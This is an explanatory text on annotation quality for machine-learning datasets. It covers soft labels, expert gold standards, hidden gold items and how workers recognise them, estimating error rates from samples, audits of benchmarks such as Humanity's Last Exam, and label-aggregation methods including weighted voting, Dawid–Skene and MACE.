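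Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels by training small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained models. They used KL divergence to measure how far each classifier's probabilities were from the annotators' split. KL divergence is the amount by which the penalty exceeds its lowest possible value. In the example, a model that gives 0.90 has a KL divergence of 0.98 − 0.67, or 0.31.

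| Data | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 on average | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

Soft labels improved accuracy only on entailment, but they brought the probabilities closer to the annotators' in all three cases. The abstract says KL divergence fell by an average of 32%, but these results average about 20%. The models' uncertainty also matched the annotators' somewhat better. On entailment, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared two sets of images and found that soft labels helped more when the images were more ambiguous. All these results are for classifiers, and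 Singh and colleagues leave models that write text to future work.

A soft label based on few annotators is a rough estimate. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, three people labeled each item yes or no, so the only possible values are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. All three agreed on 83.9% of items. But if the population is evenly divided on an item, three randomly chosen people will agree a quarter of the time, and the label will then falsely indicate certainty. If nine in ten people would say "yes", at least one of the three will say "no" 27% of the time. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, though they expect the number to vary with the subject.

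Soft labels, which train the model on the spread of annotators' answers, suit questions such as whether a remark is polite, where the range of reactions is part of what the developer wants to know. They can mislead the model on questions of fact. If 60 of 100 annotators wrongly believe that Jacob Zuma is South Africa's president, a soft label would teach the model to give that false answer a probability of 0.6.

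Testing has to change along with training, because a test that only checks the majority label scores a prediction of 0.6 the same as one of 0.9. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) mentions one alternative, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. If a model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for a 0.6 and 0.4 split, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A low distance shows that the model has reproduced the annotators' split, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with a comment that 60% of people find harmful.

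Developers can use these methods only if they have kept every annotator's label and a code identifying who gave it. Many published datasets contain only the final label, so users can't tell whether the vote was 10–0 or 6–4.

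## Checking annotations against an expert gold standard

Annotators can agree closely and all be wrong, so a developer needs a gold standard, which is a set of answers from outside the group, usually from experts. If the gold standard is ready before the project starts, the developer can mix some of its items into the ordinary work to measure each annotator's accuracy. An expert can also re-label a sample of the finished data to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains.

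### Building a gold standard

Two experts normally begin by labelling the same items without seeing each other's answers. They then discuss their differences, rewrite any rules that caused trouble and go back over the early items. The two annotators who made the reference labels for the restaurant reviews worked this way, and Donhauser and colleagues measured their agreement on each batch, as F1, before the pair discussed it:

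| Task | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 83.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| Exact passages | 63.3 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 77.0 |

Agreement on exact passages rose by almost 14 points, but agreement on categories rose by only two. The annotators had mostly agreed from the start about what a sentence was praising or criticising, and they mainly discussed which words to mark. The improvement probably didn't come just from easier sentences in the later batches, because those should have raised agreement on categories as well.

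An F1 of 77 describes the labels before the discussion, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the final gold labels are wrong. But there is no comparable figure for the final labels, and two people who share a misunderstanding will never discuss it. Keeping the original independent labels helps, because a discussion can end with the more senior person's answer rather than the better one, and the final labels won't show this.

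Gold standards are expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details for their survey of annotation papers. To test the model, they had people record 26 details about each of 72 annotation tasks. Two people read every paper and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The researchers estimated the cost at about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task.

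They started with 61 papers and kept 41. They dropped a paper if they couldn't settle how many annotation tasks it described, or if it was complicated and seemed to contain more than three. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but leaving out the most confusing papers makes anyone tested on the gold standard look more accurate than they would be on ordinary material. Keeping those papers and marking them as unsettled would avoid this.

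### Hidden gold items

Suppose each annotator meets 20 hidden gold items during a job and has to label at least 16 correctly. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 13.0% chance of getting exactly 16, a 7.2% chance of 17, and smaller chances of 18, 19 and 20. These add up to 24%, so almost a quarter of such people pass. Someone who is right 90% of the time fails 4% of the time. A stricter pass mark reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, and only a longer test reduces both:

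| Gold items | Pass mark | 90%-accurate annotator fails | 70%-accurate annotator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 24% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 20 | 18 | 32% | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 1% | 8% |
| 50 | 41 | 2% | 4% |

The share of weak annotators among those who pass also depends on how many take the test. If 80 of 100 annotators are 90% accurate and 20 are 70% accurate, about 77 of the better ones and 5 of the weaker ones pass under the 16-out-of-20 rule, so weak annotators make up 6% of those who pass. If there are 50 of each, about 48 and 12 pass, and the weak share is 20%.

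*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items a worker sees should be the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who labels 400 items should see 20 gold items, and someone who labels 2,500 should see 50. The rule suits long jobs better than short ones, because someone who labels only 100 items would see 10 gold items, which is too few to tell a good annotator from a mediocre one.

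The gold items need clear answers, because an annotator shouldn't fail for taking a defensible view of an ambiguous text. They also need a mixture of labels. If 18 of the 20 gold comments are harmless, someone who always answers "harmless" passes with 18 correct. A few wrong answers are usually a reason to retrain an annotator or send a batch back, rather than to dismiss the annotator. Developers can also use the scores to give more weight to accurate annotators' votes.

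### Gold items that annotators recognise

Annotators have a reason to look for the gold items, since their pay or access to further work may depend on how they answer them. The clearest evidence of how this can go wrong comes from video tests in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025). Workers on Mechanical Turk compared an original clip with a processed copy and rated the copy from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The gold items were pairs in which one clip was plainly worse.

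The researchers invited 26 workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious and gave them four versions of the gold items. One was the original set, one had the two clips swapped, and one had random file names. In the last, the processed clips looked the same as before, but the researchers had saved them so that their files were larger than the originals. Fifteen of the 26 passed the first three versions and failed the last, evidently because they had been choosing the larger file.

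In a later test, the researchers included clips whose compression viewers shouldn't be able to notice, so the average rating should have been about 0. It was −1.60 with no gold items, −1.92 when they used the old gold items to remove unreliable workers, and −0.09 when they used the new ones. The old items made the result worse because workers who rated clips by file size always passed them, so the researchers had kept those workers and removed some of the others.

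Naderi and Cutler also put a second set of gold items into each session and used it only to measure accuracy after the removals. Scores on the screening items overstate the accuracy of workers who passed by luck. For example, a 70%-accurate annotator who passes the 16-out-of-20 rule has scored at least 80% on those 20 items. On the second set, the remaining workers were right 97.5% of the time, but screening with the new gold items had removed 38.8% of all submissions.

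Gold items copied from an older dataset may stand out because they are longer or tidier than the rest, or mention last year's news. Repetition can also give gold items away. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports that workers flag gold questions that recur, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that annotators can collude. If every annotator gets 20 gold items from a pool of 50, any two of them share eight on average. If their ordinary items are all different, they can identify those eight by comparing notes, since any item they share must be gold. With a pool of 1,000, they would share fewer than one on average.

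Both papers describe enlarging the pool more cheaply by altering items that already have reliable labels. For example, if an answer correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, a program can replace the name with "Jacob Zuma", and the correct label becomes "false". People still need to check the altered items, because annotators may learn to spot clumsy substitutions.

### Re-labelling a random sample

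Hidden gold items measure the annotators, but the developer also needs to know how many errors remain in the finished data. Suppose an expert re-labels 400 items drawn at random and finds 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, but another 400 items would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of items. Here it is 0.10 ± 0.03, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The size of the dataset hardly matters, and 400 random items give nearly as good an estimate for two million labels as for 20,000.

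Published checks are usually smaller than this. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed quality management in 591 papers that introduced text datasets. The median sample behind a reported error rate was 200 items, and the median error rate was 6%. With a sample that size, a measured rate of 6% is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 9%. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many researchers had picked a round number. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

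Estimating a dataset's error rate from a small or biased sample can be misleading. One example is TACRED, a collection of sentences in which annotators labelled the relation between two named people or things. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another group estimated around 50%, but from a smaller and biased selection. A third group then checked the whole collection and found errors in 23.9% of it.

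Small samples can't explain this gap, however. If the true rate had been 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 errors, give or take 15, but the creators found about 20. Either their sample wasn't random or, more likely, the two groups counted different things as errors. A larger sample would have given the creators a similarly low figure, only more precise.

### Samples drawn group by group

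A random sample may contain very few items of a rare kind. To draw a stratified sample, the developer divides the data into groups and takes a set number of items from each. The developer can then compare the groups, but has to weight each one by its share of the full dataset when calculating the overall rate.

The accuracy of a checked sample can differ from that of the full dataset if the two contain different proportions of each question type. For *VL-DocIR* (2026), a test of whether a program can find the right pages in long documents, reviewers checked 800 entries and found 746 (93.25%) fully correct. A quarter of the sample were questions whose evidence was spread over several documents, and only 88.5% of those were correct, against 94.8% of the others. If such questions make up a tenth of the full dataset, about 94.2% of it is correct. If they make up half, the figure is about 91.7%.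 *VL-DocIR* acknowledges that its published interval, 91.3% to 94.8%, describes the checked entries and not the full dataset.

*MisleadQA* (2026) tests whether misleading text causes a model to make mistakes. Reviewers checked 150 of its 959 items and found a problem with one, an unweighted rate of 0.67%. The faulty item was one of 50 checked from a group that makes up a fifth of the dataset. Weighting by the known group sizes therefore gives a rate of 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%.

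Both figures are less reassuring than they look. Reviewers checked only 15 items from two of the five groups. They found no problems in those items, but a group with an 18% error rate would still produce 15 clean items about one time in 20. The reviewers also assumed that the facts behind the questions were correct and checked only whether each item followed the intended design.

### Hiding the existing label from the reviewer

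Reviewers who can see the existing label tend to ask whether it is acceptable, which makes it much easier to agree with. If the label is hidden, they have to work out the answer themselves.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models make decisions that fit a fictional character, used both kinds of review. Three experts chose the most likely of four responses to each of 176 questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the official answer on 157 questions (89.2%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 with the key and approved every one.

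Keeping the 19 answers was reasonable, since most of the experts supported each one. But the final 100% approval rate adds little to the blind result, because it came from someone who already knew the official answers. The 89.2% figure is a better estimate of how often a well-informed reader would arrive at the official answer.

Similarly, in the restaurant-review study, the doctoral student who revised existing labels left about 93% of them unchanged, while two experienced people who started from scratch never got above an F1 of 77 with each other on exact passages. The comparison is rough because the sentences were different and the existing labels had already been curated once. Still, much of the difference probably comes from passages that several readers would label differently from scratch, though each would accept the others' labels.

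Reviewers are faster when they can see the original labels, and this works for finding obvious slips, such as a positive review marked "negative". An error rate meant for publication should come from reviewers who label the items without seeing the original labels. When the two labels for an item differ, someone else can then look at both without knowing which is which.

### An expert checks the TikTok labels

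Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to re-label 120 of the 1,200 TikTok comments that several crowd workers had judged. The expert answered the same two questions as the workers without seeing their answers. The totals they report imply these counts:

| | Expert: anti-immigrant | Expert: not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: anti-immigrant | 30 | 8 |
| Crowd majority: not | 6 | 76 |

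A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The expert and the majority agreed on 106 of the 120 comments, or 88.3%, and their kappa was 0.73. Given the sample size, agreement on similar comments is probably between 81% and 93%.

The matrix also shows that the expert agreed with 79% of the crowd majority's "anti-immigrant" labels (30 of 38), compared with 93% of its "not" labels (76 of 82). A developer collecting examples of hostility can therefore expect about a fifth of them to be doubtful, even though overall agreement is close to nine in ten.

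The sample contained more anti-immigrant comments than the full set, 31.7% against 21.7%. Weighting the 79% agreement on anti-immigrant comments and the 93% agreement on other comments by their shares of the full set gives 0.217 × 79% + 0.783 × 93%, or about 90%. Hakimi and colleagues expected agreement to be somewhat higher on a purely random sample, and this calculation puts the difference at one to two points.

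The expert agreed with 96.3% of the labels on which the workers had been unanimous (78 of 81), but only 71.8% of those on which they had split (28 of 39). A developer with limited expert time could send only the split comments to the expert. In this sample, the expert would have read about a third of the comments and caught 11 of the 14 disagreements.

Hakimi and colleagues also compared the expert's labels with those of individual workers and found an average kappa of 0.65, higher than the average of 0.47 between workers. They take this as a reason to trust the majority vote. The higher agreement with the expert is encouraging, but the two averages come from different sets of comments, and kappa tends to rise when the rarer label is more common, as it was in the expert's sample.

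The check also covers only the comments used for testing models, which had at least three labels each. The 3,800 training comments had only one label each, and a single worker's vote matched the expert slightly less often, about 85% of the time. There was also only one expert, and a second might have disagreed with the first on comments that had divided the workers.

### Trainee linguists and a senior researcher

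A check by one expert is harder to interpret when agreement is generally low. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics undergraduates label every sentence in 22 TED talk transcripts, with two students for each talk. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling ("affect"), judged someone's behaviour ("judgement") or assessed a thing ("appreciation"). They had spent a semester studying the theory behind these categories, with homework and practice in pairs. A senior researcher then labelled 20 random sentences from each talk, 440 in all, as the gold standard.

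| What they labelled | Alpha, students only | Alpha, students and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sentence is evaluative | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Adding the researcher lowered agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative, from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.30. If the three pairs of people count equally, the alpha between a student and the researcher was only about 0.26. A semester of training had given the students something in common that the researcher didn't share.

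The talks about entertainment show this most clearly. The students agreed with each other more on these talks than on most subjects, but their agreement with the researcher was among the lowest. A developer who looked only at the students' agreement with each other would have ranked these labels among the best in the project. The subject itself may have little to do with this pattern, because only a few students worked on each subject, and Imamovic and colleagues found that agreement depended on which students had worked on a talk.

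Some of the students' answers were plain mistakes. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as not evaluative, although "badly" clearly is. Other cases are less certain. The researcher and one student thought that "We have knowledge" expressed appreciation, while the other student read it as a statement of fact. The other student is wrong by the gold standard, but many careful readers would agree with them.

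Annotations from a second senior researcher could have shown whether the students were at fault or the categories were too vague for anyone to apply. Imamovic and colleagues suspect both, citing fatigue and limited English as well as guidelines that never stated whether to label a sentence's explicit or implied meaning. The students and the first researcher were all non-native English speakers.

### Errors in the gold standard

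Experts make mistakes too. In the study by Snow and colleagues, the gold standard had one wrong label for the word "president". The sentence began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", but the label was for the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly chose the head of a country.

The researchers found the error because it was the only disagreement, and reading one sentence takes little time. A gold label is always worth checking when a large majority of annotators disagree with it. This check can't find errors that the annotators share with the expert, and it is less useful on hard questions, where the majority may be wrong.

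Even one wrong gold label can make an annotator's score unfair. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time is checked on 20 hidden gold items with yes-or-no answers. If one item has the wrong label, the annotator will usually lose that point, and the chance of scoring below 16 rises from 4% to 11%. An honest annotator could lose work because of the expert's mistake, so developers should let annotators challenge gold items they were marked wrong on.

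Errors in the gold labels also limit measured accuracy. If 6% of the labels are wrong, an annotator who never makes a mistake scores 94%. Klie and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 5.8% for ImageNet, 6.1% for the test part of CoNLL-2003, in which annotators marked names of people and places, and up to 30% for GoEmotions, which labels feelings in online comments. Their sources for the ImageNet figure include a 2021 audit by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, which helped make such errors in well-known datasets widely known.

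What counts as an error isn't obvious. In one of the largest audits, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years inspecting all 400,000 scanned pages in a collection used to test document classifiers. They separated pages with a wrong label from pages that fit no category and pages that fit two categories equally well. Replacing the label fixes only the first problem. A page that is both a letter and an advertisement needs two labels, so it can't be labeled correctly in a collection that allows only one label per page.

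The volunteers received the pages in batches of 1,000, each from a single category, with the criteria for that category. This meant they always knew the existing label, so the audit may have missed borderline errors that a blind review would have found. But reviewing 400,000 pages blind would have taken much longer, since the volunteers would have had to consider every category for each page.

### Benchmarks written by experts

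A difficult subject makes the problem worse, because few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very hard questions, written by specialists in many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts examine each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several language models also tried each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision.

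| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct as written | 668 |
| Revised and checked again | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

The 1,143 revisions include questions where only the explanation changed, so not all of them correct a wrong answer. The change in models' scores gives a better idea of how many questions had faulty wording or answers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33.4% on the original test and 43.3% on the revised one. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. A rise of 38 points on those questions would raise the overall score by 10 points if they made up about 26% of the test. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. So the reviewers repaired the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions, and more faults may remain among the 689 uncertain ones.

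One way to speed up a language model is to have a smaller model draft the text and the larger one accept or reject each token. One of the questions was how often the draft tokens would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the rate the theory predicts. The original answer may well be true of real machines, so the correction also depended on how the reviewers interpreted the question.

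The higher scores are weaker evidence for the revisions than they seem. Models had helped to find the faulty questions, so questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the official answer were more likely to be changed. Experts made the final decisions, but scores could be expected to rise somewhat even if a few of the changes were wrong. The reviewers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models they reported on. Its score rose about as much as its competitors' scores, so there is no sign that the changes favoured it.

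The faults also affected the models' scores more than their ranking. All seven models gained between 8 and 12 points on the revised test, and their order stayed the same, except that the revision separated two that had been tied. The original test would therefore have led to the same choice of best model, but it greatly underestimated how many hard questions a model can answer.

Experts can catch some errors by writing out their reasoning. At a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors had to write a full solution to each question they submitted, which in several cases exposed a mistake and changed the answer. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw the solutions while attempting the questions. Later, all contributors could read one another's questions and solutions, which led to further corrections, and a language model checked for inconsistencies.

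The original authors then reviewed the questions that no model had solved. These are good questions to check for errors, since models will often all fail a question whose official answer is wrong. But they aren't a random sample, so their error rate would be too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

### How often published datasets report these checks

Most published datasets don't come with an error rate. About 300 of the papers in Klie and colleagues' survey involved human annotators, and these are the shares that reported each way of estimating quality:

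| Check | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Error rate from inspecting items | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |
| None of these | 34% |

Agreement is the cheapest of the three methods because it needs no expert, but it is the only one that can't show whether the labels are correct. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as poor in about 30% of the papers. They expect it to be worse in the field as a whole, because their sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences. But some researchers may have checked their data without mentioning it.

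*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality, published between 2022 and 2024 at three large computer vision and machine learning conferences, and found a similar gap. All 47 described how well their checking method worked, but only two stated when in the process the check took place. The timing matters because a check on the first batch can still improve the guidelines, while a check on the finished data can only find errors that someone then has to pay to correct.

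Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting in computational linguistics has improved since 2018, but papers still often leave out agreement scores and how annotators settled their differences. These omissions are most common when people judge model output. *Data Annotation as Measurement* interviewed practitioners because it was hard to find any papers describing how annotation teams decide which checks to use.

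The surveys themselves depend on annotation. One researcher labelled all 591 papers for Klie and colleagues, in more than 100 hours of work, and rechecked them several times because the project couldn't pay for a second expert. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people read each paper in their gold standard. The readers were looking for facts, such as how many annotators a project had used, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.585.

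## Combining several annotators' labels into one

When several people have labelled the same item, the developer usually has to combine their answers into a single label or a probability, a step called aggregation. The simplest rule takes the answer that most annotators gave. Other rules give some annotators' votes more weight.

### Majority voting

Suppose three annotators decide whether a comment is harmful, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 0.784. For an odd number n of annotators with accuracy p, the general formula adds up the chances of every outcome with more right answers than wrong ones:

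P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n.

| Votes | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 70% of the time on average, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 75% |

More votes help only if each annotator is right more than half the time. A fourth vote doesn't improve on three if a coin flip breaks ties, because it either agrees with the existing majority or creates a tie.

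The last column shows what happens when errors aren't independent. Three-quarters of the comments are clear, and annotators get 90% of them right. The other quarter criticise a politician, which most annotators wrongly consider harmful, so they get only 10% of these right. Average accuracy is still 70%. But voting removes nearly all the errors on the clear comments and makes errors on the others almost certain, so accuracy stays at about 75% however many people vote.

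Real majority votes can be much less accurate than the formula predicts. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 560 of the entailment pairs that Snow and colleagues had workers label on Mechanical Turk. The average worker was 83.6% accurate. A majority of ten independent votes at that accuracy would be right about 99% of the time, but the actual majority was right on 89.3% of the pairs. Workers making the same mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because some reference labels are probably wrong and the average gives a worker who labelled 20 pairs the same weight as one who labelled hundreds.

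That second problem may also explain why the majority vote on music clips was right less often (69.7% of the time) than the average worker (73.3%). The workers who labelled the most clips were probably less accurate than the rest.

### Weighting the votes

When annotators' votes count equally, the majority can be less accurate than the best annotator. If one person is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the other two. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) derives a formula for the majority's accuracy when three annotators' accuracies are evenly spaced. With accuracies of 90%, 75% and 60%, the majority is right 85.5% of the time. With 90%, 80% and 70%, it is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best annotator alone.

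Weighted voting avoids the choice between ignoring people and counting them equally. The weight of an answer is its log-likelihood ratio:

weight = ln [P(this answer if the item is harmful) / P(this answer if it is harmless)]

The developer sums the weights and adds ln(share of harmful items / share of harmless items). If the total is positive, "harmful" is the more likely label.

An annotator who is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is their accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%. If the 90% annotator labels a comment "harmful" and two 60% annotators label it "harmless", the total is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39. If half of all comments are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is 0.80. An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, so their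 vote counts against the label they chose.

Many annotators are better at one label than the other. An annotator might say "harmful" on 95% of harmful items and 40% of harmless ones. Their "harmful" then has a weight of ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87, and their "harmless" has a weight of ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48. They use "harmful" freely, so it is weaker evidence than their "harmless", which they rarely say about a harmful item. If only 15% of comments are harmful, a comment that this person marks "harmful" has only a 30% chance of being harmful. A single accuracy figure would give both answers a weight of the same size, about 1.24.

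Snow and colleagues estimated these rates by counting each worker's answers on items with expert labels. They added one imaginary answer of each kind to every count, because a worker with no recorded mistakes would otherwise get an infinite weight. Weighting the votes this way raised accuracy over simple voting by 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on event ordering, averaged over groups of two to ten workers.

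These gains are probably larger than a typical project would get. The researchers fitted the weights on 19 of every 20 items and tested them on the remaining one, so they had far more expert labels than most developers can afford. The averages also include even-sized groups, where simple voting has to break ties at random and weighted voting rarely does.

### Dawid–Skene by hand

Most projects have too few gold items to estimate every annotator's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate these rates without knowing any correct answers. The paper dealt with medical records, where a patient's true response may be unknown. The voting formula is the same as before (*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, 2026), and only the source of the error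 rates differs.

The method starts with a guess at the labels, estimates the annotators' error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. In this invented example, annotators A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 comments:

| Who said "harmful" | Comments | Majority label | Probability of "harmful" after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 | Harmful | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
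| A and one other | 8 | Harmful | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| B and C, but not A | 11 | Harmful | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| A alone | 2 | Harmless | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| B alone or C alone | 28 | Harmless | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Nobody | 20 | Harmless | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The majority vote supplies the first guess, which is 50 harmful comments and 50 harmless ones.

The next step is to calculate each annotator's error rates. A labeled 39 of the 50 supposedly harmful comments "harmful" (0.78), along with two of the supposedly harmless ones (0.04). B and C each labeled 46 of the supposedly harmful comments "harmful" (0.92), along with 14 of the supposedly harmless ones (0.28).

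The third step applies these rates to each comment. For example, B and C marked 11 comments harmful that A marked harmless. If such a comment is harmful, the chance of these three answers is 0.22 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.186. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.96 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.075. The first guess had equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, so the probability that the comment is harmful is 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.075), or 0.71.

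In the second round, each of these comments counts as 0.71 of a harmful comment and 0.29 of a harmless one. A's estimated accuracy rises slightly and B's and C's fall slightly, which lowers the probability that each comment is harmful to 0.61. That probability drops below one half in the fifth round and ends at 0.12, so the method reverses the majority's label on all 11. By then, A's estimated accuracy is 96% on harmful comments and 92% on harmless ones. B and C are each at 92% on harmful comments and 59% on harmless ones, because they say "harmful" too readily.

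A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much separate error rates for each label can matter. Its annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting and votes weighted by overall accuracy both recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. However, two of the 12 simulated annotators were wrong more often than right, and the simulation made all errors independent.

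### When most annotators share an error

Dawid–Skene depends on annotators making independent errors as much as majority voting does. Suppose A, B and C label 100 comments, and their only mistakes arise because B and C both think criticism of politicians is harmful, when it is harmless under the guidelines. All three mark 40 comments harmful and 40 harmless. The other 20 criticise politicians, and only A correctly marks them harmless. Both methods would label those 20 comments harmful.

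By majority vote, 60 comments are harmful. Measured against this guess, B and C make no mistakes and A misses 20 of the 60. Because B and C appear never to have called a harmless comment harmful, the next round assigns those 20 comments zero probability of being harmless, and the estimates never change. The developer ends up with 20 wrong labels, and A, the only annotator who followed the guidelines, gets the lowest score.

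Adding a few gold items to the calculation doesn't help much. If an expert marks five of the 20 comments harmless and the developer holds those labels fixed, the other 15 still have a 0.95 probability of being harmful. B and C now have an estimated false-alarm rate of one in eight. If their errors were independent, they would both wrongly flag only one harmless comment in 64, so the other 15 still seem more likely to be harmful. The expert would have to label 12 of the 20 before the labels on the rest changed. It is more useful for the developer to read the five errors and see that B and C have misunderstood the same rule.

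With only three annotators and two labels, the method can't detect the problem by itself. It estimates seven numbers (each annotator's two rates and the share of harmful items) from seven independent frequencies, so it can fit the votes perfectly even if its assumptions are false.

The result also depends on the starting guess. Reversing every label and turning 90%-accurate annotators into 10%-accurate ones would explain the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the version in which most annotators are right, even if most are actually wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that it is hard to guarantee how well Dawid–Skene performs, because its likelihood can have several peaks and the repeated steps may stop at a lower one. Snow and colleagues cite a 2004 review in which Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found shortcomings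 in several related models and stressed the importance of a gold standard.

### MACE and later methods

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the problem by assuming that annotators who try always give the correct label. On each item, an annotator either tries or "spams", which means answering by a fixed habit that ignores the text. Someone who tries 80% of the time and otherwise clicks "harmful" will mark every harmful comment and a fifth of the harmless ones as harmful. The MACE program uses the annotators' labels to estimate how often each person tries and how they answer when they don't.

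On the Mechanical Turk data from 2008, MACE was 93% accurate on entailment and 94% on event ordering, compared with 90% and 93% for majority voting. Its trust scores were also a better guide to which workers were reliable than each worker's average kappa with the others. The trust scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with workers' real accuracy on all three tasks tested, while the correlation for average kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

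MACE can also leave out the items it is least certain about. When it left out the least certain quarter, accuracy on the rest reached 98% on both tasks. This is useful to a developer who has more data than they need, but the remaining items are easier than the full collection. MACE's assumption that honest annotators never err also fits poorly when a group of annotators has misread the guidelines.

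Newer methods also account for the difficulty of each item. The simplest, from educational testing, uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the two answers' scores with the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. Under this formula, an annotator is right 73% of the time when their ability is one point above the item's difficulty and 27% of the time when it is one point below. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid–Skene to include difficulty, guessing and how well an item separates good annotators from poor ones. Wullschleger and colleagues compared similar models with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and others on six datasets. Their models came first on four, but by small margins.

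They also warn that such models can give a low ability score to an annotator who holds a valid minority view. Munir and colleagues make the same objection to statistical aggregation in general. On questions of taste or values, it may be better to keep the spread of labels than to combine them into one.

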